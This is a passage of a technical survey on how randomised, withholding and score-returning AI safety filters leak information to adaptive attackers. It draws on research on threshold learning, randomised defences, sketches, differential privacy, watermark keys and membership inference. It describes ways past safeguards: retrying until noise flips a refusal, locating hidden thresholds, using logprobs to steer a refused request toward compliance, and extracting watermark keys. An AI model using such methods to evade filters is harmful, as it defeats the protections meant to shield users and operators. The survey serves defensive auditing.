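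*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) had already found this pattern in a different setting, where a learner asks for labels and the labeller sometimes abstains. If abstentions become more frequent towards the boundary, the learner can find the boundary from them alone, even where the labels are close to random. Suppose that at distance Δ from the boundary, the chance of getting a label is Δ^α and the chance that the label is wrong is ½ − Δ^β. To locate the boundary to within η, an earlier method needed about η^(−α−2β) queries, while theirs needs about η^(−α). With α = 0.5, β = 1 and η = 1%, that is 100,000 queries versus 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the abstention rate is the same everywhere, as with a coin flip, abstentions don't help the learner.

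### The two query rates

For filters with many features, Gaikwad gives the number of queries that a learner needs as

coin flip: k ≈ d θ log(1/η) / t

near the boundary: k ≈ d log(1/η)

Both formulas leave out constants and slowly growing factors. η is the share of ordinary traffic on which the attacker's reconstruction disagrees with the real filter, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of boundaries is. It is the size of the largest set of points that boundaries in the family can divide into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way. A threshold on a line has VC dimension 1, and a linear boundary has a VC dimension one higher than the number of features.

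The disagreement coefficient θ measures how quickly ordinary decisions narrow down the candidate boundaries. For a given r, it considers all the boundaries that differ from the true one on at most a share r of traffic. The share of traffic on which at least one of them differs, divided by r, gives a ratio, and θ is the largest value of that ratio over all true boundaries and all r ≥ η. For a threshold on a line with evenly spread scores, the close candidates differ from the true threshold only within a strip containing a share 2r of traffic, so θ is 2. If a filter instead blocks either one of 100 equally common topics or none, each blocking candidate differs from "none" on only 1% of traffic, but together they cover all of it, so θ is 100. An attacker who asks about one topic rules out only one candidate and may have to ask about all 100.

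The table evaluates the formulas at d = 10 and η = 1%, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms in base 2, so only comparisons between the numbers are meaningful.

| Rule | Attempts for someone who knows the boundary | Queries to learn it, θ = 1 | Queries to learn it, θ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 1 | 66 | 6,640 |
| Withhold 30% by coin flip | 1.43 on average | 95 | 9,490 |
| Withhold 30% near the boundary | No number is enough | 66 | 66 |

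The large gap in the last column comes mostly from the near-boundary rule, which gives a learner extra signal. Withholding 30% of decisions at random slows a learner only by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), about 1.43, compared with a filter that always gives its decision. An operator who wants to keep the boundary secret should therefore avoid the near-boundary rule and shouldn't expect much protection from random withholding.

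Mixing the rules doesn't help much. If the filter applies the coin-flip rule to a share λ of queries and the near-boundary rule to the rest, an attacker who knows the boundary succeeds after 1/(λt) attempts on average. A learner needs about 1/((1 − λ)t) times as many queries as under the near-boundary rule alone, up to the number needed under the coin-flip rule. At λ = 0.5, the attacker needs 2.9 attempts on average and the learner needs about 2.9 times as many queries. When θ is 100, λ has to be about 0.99 for the learner to need as many queries as under the coin-flip rule, and the attacker then succeeds after 1.44 attempts on average.

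Giving the same reply to withheld and blocked requests hides more. The near-boundary rule then becomes an ordinary filter with a stricter threshold, b − w. Attackers still can't get anything accepted close to b, and learners can no longer tell when they are near it. But the filter refuses acceptable requests in the band outright instead of sending them to review. In the example, these requests are 15% of all traffic, far too many for most services to refuse, so w would have to be much smaller.

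### Limits of the result

In one dimension the two rates match. A learner who can write requests with any score halves the interval under either rule, and the coin flip only raises the number of queries needed for η = 1% from 7 to 10. The rates also match, up to constants, for linear boundaries when traffic has a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. Gaikwad states both exceptions, so the gap is a worst case and an operator has no reason to expect it for a particular filter.

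The fast rate for the near-boundary rule also requires a band no wider than roughly η. With w = 0.15, a withheld decision locates b only to within 0.15. In one dimension, b lies halfway between the edges of the band, so an attacker could locate it more precisely by finding them. This requires sharp edges, and Gaikwad doesn't rely on them.

One step in the proof of the slow rate doesn't seem to fit the paper's model. The model allows attackers to send any query, but the proof assumes that their queries hit the few decisive requests about as rarely as ordinary traffic does. An attacker who knew which requests were decisive could send them. The slow rate holds in some cases, such as the filter with 100 topics, but it may be less general than the theorem states. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and an auditor should treat its rates as a guide to where leakage comes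 from.

The experiments test something related but different. Gaikwad trained a linear classifier on each of seven tasks: predicting income from census data, telling apart two image classes (two tasks), and four text tasks, including detecting toxic comments. A simulated attacker sent random queries and trained a copy on the responses, which contained either the label alone or the label and a counterfactual, the nearest point on the opposite side of the classifier's boundary.

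The attacker with counterfactuals needed far fewer queries than one using random queries to bring the copy's disagreement with the original down to 2%. It needed about 5 times fewer for sports news and handwritten digits, 10 times fewer for clothing images, over 25 times fewer for income, 40 times fewer for question types, and 200 times fewer for sentiment and toxic comments. The 200-fold advantage is over random queries, although the abstract describes it as an advantage over a published method that uses only labels. Gaikwad ran that method, ActiveThief, only on the income task, where the copy's error after 200 queries was 9.5% with random queries, 5.3% with ActiveThief and 1.8% with counterfactuals.

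No filter in this experiment withheld a decision because an input was close to the boundary, and a counterfactual contains far more information than the words "review needed". In principle, a single counterfactual is enough to reveal a linear boundary, because the line from a point to the nearest point across the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. The simulated attacker didn't use this, so the factors partly reflect how the copy was trained. They are better evidence about explanations than about withholding. For example, a refusal that suggests the closest acceptable wording could help an attacker in a similar way.

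A separate simulation tested an attacker who knows the boundary. In 200 trials of up to 50 queries on two of the tasks, the attacker always succeeded against coin-flip withholding and never against near-boundary withholding. The near-boundary result was certain in advance, because every query the attacker could send fell inside the withholding band.

### Averaging over randomised image classifiers

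Researchers had already tested fresh randomness on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small to see. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find such a change by computing the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel slightly would affect the classifier's error, and repeatedly adjusting the pixels in small steps to increase that error. Several defences added randomness to each classification, for instance by resizing the picture at random. The gradient then varied between draws, so attacks that relied on a single draw adjusted the pixels in the wrong direction.

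In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, misleading or random. They defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, under the conditions each defence's designers had set. The attacker knew the classifier and the distribution of its randomness, but not the specific random values drawn.

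To attack randomised defences, researchers averaged the gradient over several random draws before each step. This works because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average error, which the attacker wants to increase. One defence switched off internal units of the network at random, and averaging ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%, with no pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range. Another resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had called an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible. Its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten test draws. The attacker had therefore found changes that worked for practically every draw.

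These attackers did all their averaging on their own computers. Someone who can reach a filter only through its interface has no gradients and needs a separate query for each random draw, which makes the attack slower and easier to notice. But they can still average out the noise by repeating queries if the filter draws new noise each time.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obscured gradients, such as random search succeeding where a gradient attack fails, but cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and that noise-injecting defences can pass it and still fail against a tailored attack. An audit of a randomised filter should therefore include an attack designed after the defence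 is final, with full knowledge of how the filter draws its randomness.

### Whether the randomness was doing the work

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the random draws in three randomised defences, so that every picture always received the same noise. One defence, randomised smoothing, adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Against gradient attacks, its fixed and random versions performed about equally once the vote covered five or more copies. The second defence, which uses a generative model to clean up a noisy picture, also performed almost identically with fixed noise.

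The third defence cleans up noisy pictures with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Under attack, it kept 88% accuracy when its noise was random and 67% when it used a single fixed noise pattern, so variation did help. But very little was needed, since alternating between two patterns gave 83% and using three matched the fully random version.

Lucas and colleagues also tested an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and succeeds if it is misclassified even once. As the repeat formula predicts, the random version of smoothing did worse than the fixed one at every setting they tried, including the 100 noisy copies its designers had used.

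*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness. The operator draws several sets of random values in advance, runs the classifier with each and takes the majority vote. The paper proves that the resulting deterministic classifier's performance under attack stays close to the original's. It also argues for removing the randomness even where there are no attackers, because critical decisions should come out the same way for the same input. However, the saved draws become a fixed secret that attackers can try to learn.

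### When a random choice of classifier helps

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to argue for randomness. It models attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If neither side randomises, the game has no equilibrium, because whichever side moves last can improve its result. The paper also shows that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the randomised classifier kept 55% accuracy under a strong attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, the usual deterministic method.

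Randomising helps when, for example, an operator has two filters and an attacker can reword a harmful request to pass either one but not both. Either filter used alone always fails, but if the operator picks one at random for each query, any rewording gets through only half the time.

Other theorems appear to contradict this by showing that some deterministic classifier is always optimal. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) explain that those theorems consider every possible classifier, while a developer has only a limited set to choose from. A random mixture can beat every member of such a set if, as in the example, an attacker can't exploit all the members' weaknesses at once. But when there are only two classes, such as "allow" and "block", they prove that a deterministic classifier built from the mixture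 does at least as well.

Let h(x) be the chance that the random filter allows request x. An attacker with a harmful request picks the wording with the highest h, called m, and succeeds with probability m. A deterministic filter with a fixed level u allows x only if h(x) exceeds u. The attacker's best wording gets past the deterministic filters with u below m, which make up a share m of the levels between 0 and 1. Their average error on harmful requests therefore equals the random filter's error. The same holds for harmless requests, so at least one level must do at least as well as the random filter.

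With the two filters from the example, a level of 0.5 or more means running both and blocking the request if either blocks it. The attacker then never succeeds, but running both filters takes more computation and the operator will refuse more harmless requests. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that choosing one filter at random is attractive in practice because it saves computation. They add that later studies found existing versions of this method more vulnerable than their designers had claimed.

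Randomness may be more useful when a safeguard chooses among more than two responses, such as a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the theory covers only two classes, and concludes that randomisation can play a crucial role when there are more.

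These game-theoretic results measure the average error on a single attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say so in the 2023 paper and contrast their measure with the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues studied. The difference matters a lot for a filter behind a public interface. If the operator picks between two filters at random on each attempt, an attacker with a 50% chance per attempt has a 97% chance of getting through within five attempts.

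*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) comes closest to describing a filter with a random threshold. In its game, the best defence is to choose at random among several threshold classifiers, because an attacker who knows a single threshold can stay just on the permitted side of it. Through a public interface, an attacker can still attack a random threshold by resubmitting an input until it passes if the filter draws a new threshold each time, or by using binary search to locate the threshold if it stays fixed.

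## How long a fixed random secret stays secret

A few queries are enough to locate a fixed random threshold. Other secrets last longer, and some last indefinitely. How long a secret lasts depends on how much of it shows in the outputs and whether anyone can work backwards from the outputs to the secret.

Proofs about randomised mechanisms often take the form "for any given input, the mechanism answers correctly with probability 99%", where the probability is over the random draw. This assumes that whoever picks the input knows nothing about the draw, but an adaptive attacker learns something about it from every output. After enough queries, the attacker may be able to find an input that the mechanism gets wrong under that draw. If the draw is fixed, the mechanism will get that input wrong every time.

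### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter records a set in far less memory than a full list but makes occasional mistakes. The classic design has a row of bits, all initially 0, and several randomly chosen hash functions that each map an item to a position in the row. Adding an item sets the bits at its positions to 1. An item passes a later check if all its bits are 1, so members of the set always pass, but a non-member also passes if other items have set all its bits. The software chooses the hash functions once and keeps them, so they are a fixed secret. For a false-positive rate f, any such filter needs at least log₂(1/f) bits per item, or 6.6 bits at f = 1%.

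Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of a mail provider that keeps its approved senders in a Bloom filter and marks all other mail as spam. A spammer can test a sender address by using it to email their own inbox. By trial and error, the spammer finds one passing address per 100 tests, but a spammer who could reconstruct the filter would have an endless supply.

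A filter with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. The spammer tests random addresses and rules out every state that disagrees with a result. A state that is wrong about a share η of addresses survives k tests with probability (1 − η)^k, which is less than e^(−ηk). The chance that any such state survives is therefore below δ once

k = (m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / η

With 1,000 approved senders and f = 1%, m is about 6,640. Predicting false positives reliably requires η to be well below f. At η = 0.1% and δ = 5%, k is 4.6 million tests. After that many, at least nine in ten of the addresses that the reconstruction accepts will really pass. Naor and Yogev's bound has the same form, on the order of m/f queries.

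The calculation counts queries but not computing time, and nobody can check 2^6,640 states one by one. Naor and Yogev prove that whether a practical shortcut exists depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one-way functions didn't exist, an efficient attack would work on every Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory. If they do exist, as cryptographers believe, the provider can defend the filter by scrambling each address with a secret key before checking it. The spammer's chosen addresses then reach the filter as if they were random, and past results give practically no help in predicting the result for an untried address. The key adds almost no memory, and Naor and Yogev's version, which uses the encryption circuits in ordinary processors, runs about as fast as an unprotected filter.

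Randomising a filter's answers at query time cannot replace the key. Naor and Yogev consider a filter that sometimes answers "yes" at random, so the same address can pass one day and fail the next. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient attack on this filter still succeeds after on the order of m/f² queries.

The keyed hash that makes a filter's coin toss permanent for each request is secure for the same reason, since seeing 1,000 wordings refused doesn't help anyone predict the toss for the next one. But both mechanisms treat inputs as arbitrary labels, whereas a classifier has to give similar requests similar scores. Scrambling the text first would destroy that similarity, so decisions based on content need a different remedy.

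### Hiding the secrets with differential privacy

The obvious remedy is to use a new copy of the mechanism, with a new secret, for every query, which takes k copies for k queries. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, found a method in which the number of copies grows much more slowly than the number of queries. They designed it for algorithms that estimate a property of a data stream, such as the number of distinct items.

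1. Draw c secrets independently and run one copy of the mechanism with each. On any input fixed in advance, a copy has to be right with high probability, 9/10 in the paper.

2. Give every input to all the copies.

3. Combine their answers into a noisy median, or for yes-or-no answers a noisy majority vote, and release only the result.

4. Choose the noise so that the result satisfies differential privacy with respect to the secrets.

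Differential privacy normally protects people in a database. It requires that replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor e^ε, where a small ε means strong protection. A common version also allows a small probability of failure. Hassidim and colleagues treat the list of c secrets as the database, so replacing one secret can only slightly change what the attacker sees. This does not protect the users' data.

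This works because differential privacy prevents overfitting. An attacker who has seen only private outputs can't design a query that suits the existing secrets much better than it would suit newly drawn ones. If a new copy would answer the query correctly with probability 9/10, the proof shows that, except with small probability, at least 4/5 of the existing copies also answer it correctly. The median then lies among the correct answers.

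Replacing one secret changes the vote count by at most 1, so noise of typical size 1/ε is enough to protect one response. The number of copies, c, must be well above 1/ε so that the noise doesn't overwhelm the vote. Over k queries, the total leakage is close to ε√k, because some responses point towards the true secret and others away from it, and much of the effect cancels, as in a random walk. It would be kε if every response shifted the attacker's beliefs in the same direction. To keep the total at a small constant, ε must be about 1/√k, which requires noise of about √k and therefore about √k copies. For 10,000 queries that is roughly 100 copies, compared with 10,000 if each query had its own, ignoring constants and logarithms.

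Those constants are too large to ignore in practice, so the figure of 100 shouldn't be used to plan a system. Taken literally, the conditions in Hassidim and colleagues' proof require about 70 million copies at 10,000 queries and δ = 5%, and they require fewer copies than one per query only beyond about three trillion queries. The proof establishes the growth rate and isn't optimised for small constants, so a careful design should need far fewer copies.

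One of the logarithms comes from retries. Each query gets fresh noise, so an attacker can repeat a request until the noise changes the decision. Suppose 67 of 100 copies vote to block, and the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell) with scale 10. The noisy count falls below 50 in 9% of queries, so the attacker has a 91% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. For all k answers to be right, the majority needs a margin that grows with log k.

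Two refinements reduce the computation or storage required. *Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries* (Cherapanamjeri, Silwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that stores about √k copies, up to a logarithmic factor, but whose computation per query grows only logarithmically. The method of Hassidim and colleagues needs fewer copies when the correct answer rarely changes, because repeating an old answer leaks very little. A count that rises to a million, reported to within 10%, changes only about 145 times, so the number of copies depends on √145, regardless of the number of queries. This second refinement would hardly help an AI filter, since an attacker can keep changing the correct answer by alternating between requests that the filter should allow and requests that it should block.

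### Attacks on sketches

Whether a mechanism could work with fewer than √k copies depends partly on what attacks are possible. Researchers have studied these attacks most closely for sketches, which are small random summaries of large datasets. The AMS sketch estimates the sum of the squared item counts in a stream. In its simplest form, it gives each item a secret sign, +1 or −1, adds up the signs of the items as they arrive, and reports the square of the total. For 50 different items chosen in advance, it reports 50 on average, which is correct.

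*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, a July 2026 survey by Woodruff and Zhou, describes an attack on this sketch that keeps an item only if adding it raises the reported value enough. With a single total, the value rises only if the new item has the same sign as those already kept. After trying 100 items, the attacker has kept about 50, all with the same sign, and the sketch reports about 2,500 instead of about 50. Practical versions combine many totals, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

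An attacker can succeed with less informative outputs. CountSketch, a standard tool for finding the most frequent items, keeps several rows of totals, each with its own random hash functions. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses only the list of items the sketch reports, without their estimated counts. Each query contained two equally frequent items, with room for only one of them on the list, and a random collection of rare items that determined which one was reported. The attack saved the collections that kept one of the two, item 1, off the list. Each collection lowered the estimate for item 1 only slightly on average, but when the attack combined them, the bias grew faster than the noise. In a final query that included all the saved collections, item 1 was by far the most frequent item, but the sketch did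 not report it.

According to a formula that Cohen and colleagues fitted to their simulations, it takes about 500 queries to a sketch with 100 rows for the bias to equal the noise, and 8,000 for it to reach four times the noise. Only the final query depends on earlier responses, so someone who observed ordinary traffic might be able to construct it. The useful queries were those near the decision boundary, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the sketch would be more robust if every input were far from it. The operator of a public AI filter can't ensure this, because attackers write their own requests.

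Cohen and colleagues also built a noisy version of the sketch that uses differential privacy internally. It withstands a number of queries that grows with the square of its size, and they show that it fails after about that many queries. Woodruff and Zhou report similar limits for other sketches. In the table, s is the size of the sketch, and the entries omit constants and most logarithms.

| Sketch | Adaptive queries that break it |
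|---|---|
| CountSketch with its usual estimator | s |
| Counters of distinct items in the HyperLogLog family, if the attacker can also remove items | s |
| Certain sketches based on hashing | s² |
| MinHash and other "monotone" sketches of sets | s² |
| Linear sketches over the real numbers | s² |
| Any sketch of sets that allows merging | s⁴ |

If an attack breaks a sketch of size s with s² queries, a sketch needs a size of at least about √k to survive k queries. The square root is therefore close to the best possible for these families, and better proofs can't remove it.

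This doesn't hold for all mechanisms. Woodruff and Zhou describe a newer algorithm that correctly estimates the AMS quantity for adaptive streams with both insertions and deletions. Its memory grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of possible items, as long as the stream isn't vastly longer than that number. It can do this because it isn't a linear sketch. Woodruff and Zhou think perhaps the central open question is which other problems have such algorithms. They also cite a result that allows an exponential number of queries if no single item appears in more than about s² of them, so it may help to limit how often attackers can reuse the same material as well as how many queries they can make.

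### Which assumptions hold for AI safeguards

No one appears to have published an analysis of a deployed AI safeguard in these terms. Woodruff and Zhou's motivating examples include recommendation systems, databases, radar and trading, but no refusal mechanism. Whether the results apply to an AI safeguard therefore depends on whether it meets their assumptions, most importantly that the correct answer doesn't depend on the secret. For example, the number of distinct items in a stream is the same whatever hash functions the software draws.

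A hidden threshold fails this test because the threshold determines the answer. Suppose an operator draws 100 thresholds evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 and decides each case by a noisy vote among them. The vote changes from "allow" to "block" near 0.6, and an attacker can find that point by searching or guess it from the range. Differential privacy would hide the individual thresholds but still reveal the point where the vote changes, which is all the attacker needs.

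How long a randomly chosen set of filters stays secret depends on how the operator uses it. Suppose the operator owns 20 filters, secretly picks 5 and blocks a request if any of the 5 flags it. There are 15,504 possible sets, or 13.9 bits, so an attacker needs to see at least 14 decisions to be sure of identifying the set. An attacker who has a test request for each filter that only that filter flags needs at most 19, so the set would stay secret only slightly longer than a threshold would.

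A noisy vote among many randomly drawn filters fits the theory better, because whether a request is harmful does not depend on the draw. But the guarantee requires most possible filters to be right about every possible request. Nobody can prove this for learned classifiers, and the evidence is against it. In image-classifier experiments, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found changes to images that fooled a randomised defence on almost every draw. A request that fooled the filters in the same way would defeat the vote even if the attacker knew none of the secrets, and adding more filters would not help.

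Running many copies also takes much more computation for classifiers than for sketches. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computation, so running 100 copies on every request would take nearly 24 times as much computation as the model itself. The approach of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues would run fewer copies per request, but the operator would still have to train and store all of them.

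The guarantee also assumes that the attacker sees only the combined answer. It doesn't cover the delay or wording of a refusal if either depends on one particular copy. Andoni, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, point out that noise suits numbers and yes-or-no decisions but not a search that has to return a specific item from a dataset. One of their solutions divides the data into groups, asks a protected yes-or-no question about each group, and then searches a group for which the answer was "yes". A filter's "allow" or "block" is therefore easier to protect with noise than a refusal that quotes the most similar known attack.

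Watermark keys partly meet the main assumption. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that a detector with the right key can recognise. In a common design, the key marks some words as favoured at each position, the model uses them more often than chance, and the detector counts them. Text that a person wrote without access to the detector is independent of the key, so the usual guarantee of few false alarms holds. Once outsiders can query the detector, they can learn about the key from texts that score close to its threshold, because changing one word can change the verdict. Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of borderline signal against CountSketch.

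Adding copies is difficult here, because the detector can only find a key's pattern if the model has put it into the text. With 100 keys, the model would have to fit 100 patterns into the same words, so each would be much fainter. Adding noise to the detector's score is easier, but it makes short texts harder to identify. Restricting access to the detector would probably protect the key better than either method.

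### Rotating the secret

Replacing the secret regularly limits how many queries an attacker can use against each one. Naor and Yogev describe a Bloom filter that switches to a second, independently drawn filter after a certain number of queries. The set of false positives changes completely at the switch, so the attacker can't use what they learned about the old filter to infer anything about the new one.

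Rotating a secret only works if the operator replaces it before the attacker has learned it. Six queries can locate a threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 to within 0.01. If the operator draws a new threshold every day, the attacker therefore needs six queries a day to find it, provided they can write requests with suitable scores. Changing the threshold every five queries would keep its exact value hidden, but it would then behave almost like fresh randomness, and the attacker could succeed by retrying instead. Rotation is more useful for a secret that takes thousands of queries to learn. The operator has to count queries from all accounts together, since attackers can pool what they learn.

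Rotation also doesn't protect anything that stays the same. The range of thresholds is the same every day, so a request scoring below 0.4 always passes. If the operator keeps choosing 5 filters from the same 20, the attacker's 19 test requests remain useful after each change. A request that gets past all 20 filters never needs to be adapted.

Replacing keys is a particular problem for watermarks, because text generated last year is still marked with last year's key. The detector has to keep trying old keys to recognise that text, and every key adds false alarms. If each key wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts, independently of the others, a detector that tries 50 weekly keys wrongly flags 4.9% of human texts. An attacker who has learned an old key can also keep forging watermarked text for as long as the detector accepts that key.

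## What log-probabilities, scores and visible reasoning add

An attacker who sees only decisions has to estimate probabilities by counting outcomes. Some interfaces return the probability itself, either as a token's logprob or as a filter's score. Some also show the reasoning that led to an answer. An attacker can learn more from one such response than from thousands of decisions.

### One logprob against a million samples

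Suppose a model opens its answer to a certain request with "Sorry" once in 10,000 times. The number of these refusals in a sample typically varies by the square root of its expected value. If 100 are expected, the typical variation is 10, or 10%. Estimating the probability to within 10% therefore takes about 100 refusals, which means about a million samples, or nearly four million for 95% confidence.

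If the interface returns the logprob of "Sorry", one response is enough to find the probability that the model starts its reply with that word. A logprob of −9.21 means a probability of about 1 in 10,000, since e^(−9.21) ≈ 0.0001. The same calculation applies to the case that interests an attacker, a request that the model nearly always refuses but answers with "Sure" once in 10,000 times.

If a mechanism triggers with probability 1 in 10,000, observing a single decision conveys at most 0.0015 bits. A logprob between −10 and 0, reported to three decimals, can convey up to 13.3 bits because it has 10,000 possible values.

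However, a logprob describes only one token, and refusals can open in many ways. The word "I" may begin "I can't help with that" or "I can explain". To get the full refusal probability, an observer has to follow each likely opening until it is clear whether the model is refusing, then add up the probabilities of the refusals. Interfaces also list only the most likely tokens, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 may not appear. The model's logprobs also carry no information about a separate filter that might block the answer.

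### From blind retries to guided search

Suppose one wording of a refused request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting "Sure" and another has a 2 in 10,000 chance. An attacker who sees only decisions gets a refusal almost every time from both, and needs about 80,000 samples of each to pick the better one with an error probability δ of 5%. An attacker who sees log-probabilities needs only one query for each wording.

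The attacker can then keep the better wording and vary it again. Twelve successive doublings would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 41%. Such a path may not exist, and each doubling may take many tries, but the attacker can see whether each change raised the probability. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer queries and succeed more often when they use scores instead of labels alone.

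Visible reasoning can show an attacker how to revise a refused prompt, for example when it attributes the refusal to a single detail. It may also contain some of the material that the final answer withholds. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its answer, so it can mislead an attacker who relies on it.

### What researchers extracted in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used logprobs to recover part of the models themselves. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector, typically with a few thousand entries, by a fixed matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 in all. If the internal vector has 4,096 entries, the lists of logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, whatever the requests. Someone who collects enough complete lists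 can count those directions to find the model's width, and can reconstruct the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this bias to bring any token they wanted into the top five. For under $20, they recovered the whole matrix of two older OpenAI models, Ada (width 1,024) and Babbage (width 2,048). They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than $2,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

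After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, and Google also changed its interface. Carlini and colleagues then showed that they could still recover logits without logprobs by searching for the bias at which the model's chosen token changed, though this took more queries.

Neither paper located a refusal boundary, and the matrix is a small part of a model. The findings matter for safeguards because features that looked harmless separately revealed information when combined. Showing only five tokens hid little once senders could choose which five, so an auditor should test an interface's features in combination.

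### What interfaces return today

OpenAI still returns logprobs, but for fewer of its models. Its *Using logprobs* (2023) gave a limit of five top tokens per position. The limit has since risen to 20, according to *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library. In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, answer text can include logprobs, but the separate format for refusals has no field for them. Because logprobs require reasoning to be off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return none.

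Models that should return logprobs don't always do so. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that requesting 20 top tokens now works on GPT-5.4 with reasoning off but still fails on GPT-5.4 mini. According to another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, requesting 20 also works on the older GPT-4.1 nano. An auditor should therefore test each model rather than rely on the documentation.

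The documentation of LangChain, a library that connects programs to language models, describes a setting for Google's models that returns 1 to 20 candidates at each step. Anthropic's interface has long had no setting for log-probabilities.

The large providers mostly hide the full reasoning. OpenAI can return encrypted reasoning tokens, which a developer can send back in the next turn but can't read. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, this is the default when a developer has chosen not to store the conversation with OpenAI. OpenAI and Google introduced readable summaries of the reasoning in 2025, and Anthropic also offers them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see every logit and all of the reasoning.

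### Scores that reveal training examples

A filter's scores can also expose people whose conversations are in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a text tries to find out whether the filter was trained on it. A filter that detects distress learns from conversations with users in distress, so confirming that a conversation was in its training data could reveal that a particular person was in crisis.

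Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, assume an attacker who has the conversation and its label, "safe" or "unsafe", and who sees the probability that the filter gives to each label. (The paper's overview diagram mentions only decisions, but the attack needs the probabilities.) The attacker also has a reference classifier trained on similar data, and computes

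membership score = ln P_filter(label) − ln P_reference(label)

If the filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the reference classifier gives it 0.50, the score is 0.64. A high score suggests that the filter memorised the example, because a similar classifier gave the correct label a much lower probability. On easy examples both probabilities are close to 1, so the score is near 0 whether or not the example was in the training data. The attacker therefore uses a third classifier to select conversations near the decision boundary.

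Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as filters, using 800 to 5,000 examples each. The first type of filter judged single requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The second judged longer dialogues and had to distinguish attempts to bypass safeguards from ordinary chats. The third judged several conversations by the same person, drawn from emotional-support dialogues, therapy transcripts and ordinary chats. The fourth combined all three kinds of data.

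The main measure was the chance that a random training example gets a higher membership score than a random example from outside the training data, where 50% is guessing. The reference-classifier attack reached 51% to 87% without selecting examples, depending on the model and how it was trained. Choosing examples near the boundary added 2 to 22 percentage points. In a separate test on filters that screened Reddit posts for depression, boundary selection raised the figure from 61–65% to 87%, although this test used only 20 boundary examples per label.

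According to the abstract, boundary selection lets the attack recover 19% of the conversations flagged for distress at a false-positive rate of 5%. But an appendix lists 18.9% for one of the multi-conversation filters among results that didn't use boundary selection, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

What that figure means in practice also depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. If half were, as in the experiments, about four in five of the attack's identifications would be correct. If only 1% were, the attack would make 19 correct identifications and 495 false ones among 10,000 candidates.

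The filters were trained on far less data than a production filter would be. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack a deployed system and that a good reference classifier may be hard to get. Returning only decisions prevents this version of the attack, but other researchers have published membership attacks that use only labels.

An operator can also reduce the risk during training. When Hughes and colleagues duplicated training examples to make up for scarce data, the attack's success near the boundary rose by 11 points with two copies and 14 with four. Adding paraphrases instead lowered it by 8 and 10 points and made the filter more accurate than one trained without extra copies.

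### Withholding, truncating, rounding and adding noise

An operator who wants to limit what scores reveal has four basic options.

| Defence | What an attacker can still do | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold scores | Estimate probabilities by counting decisions | All direct information about confidence |
| Return only the top few | Use every probability that makes the list | Information about rare tokens |
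| Round | Notice when a change crosses a rounding step | Small differences |
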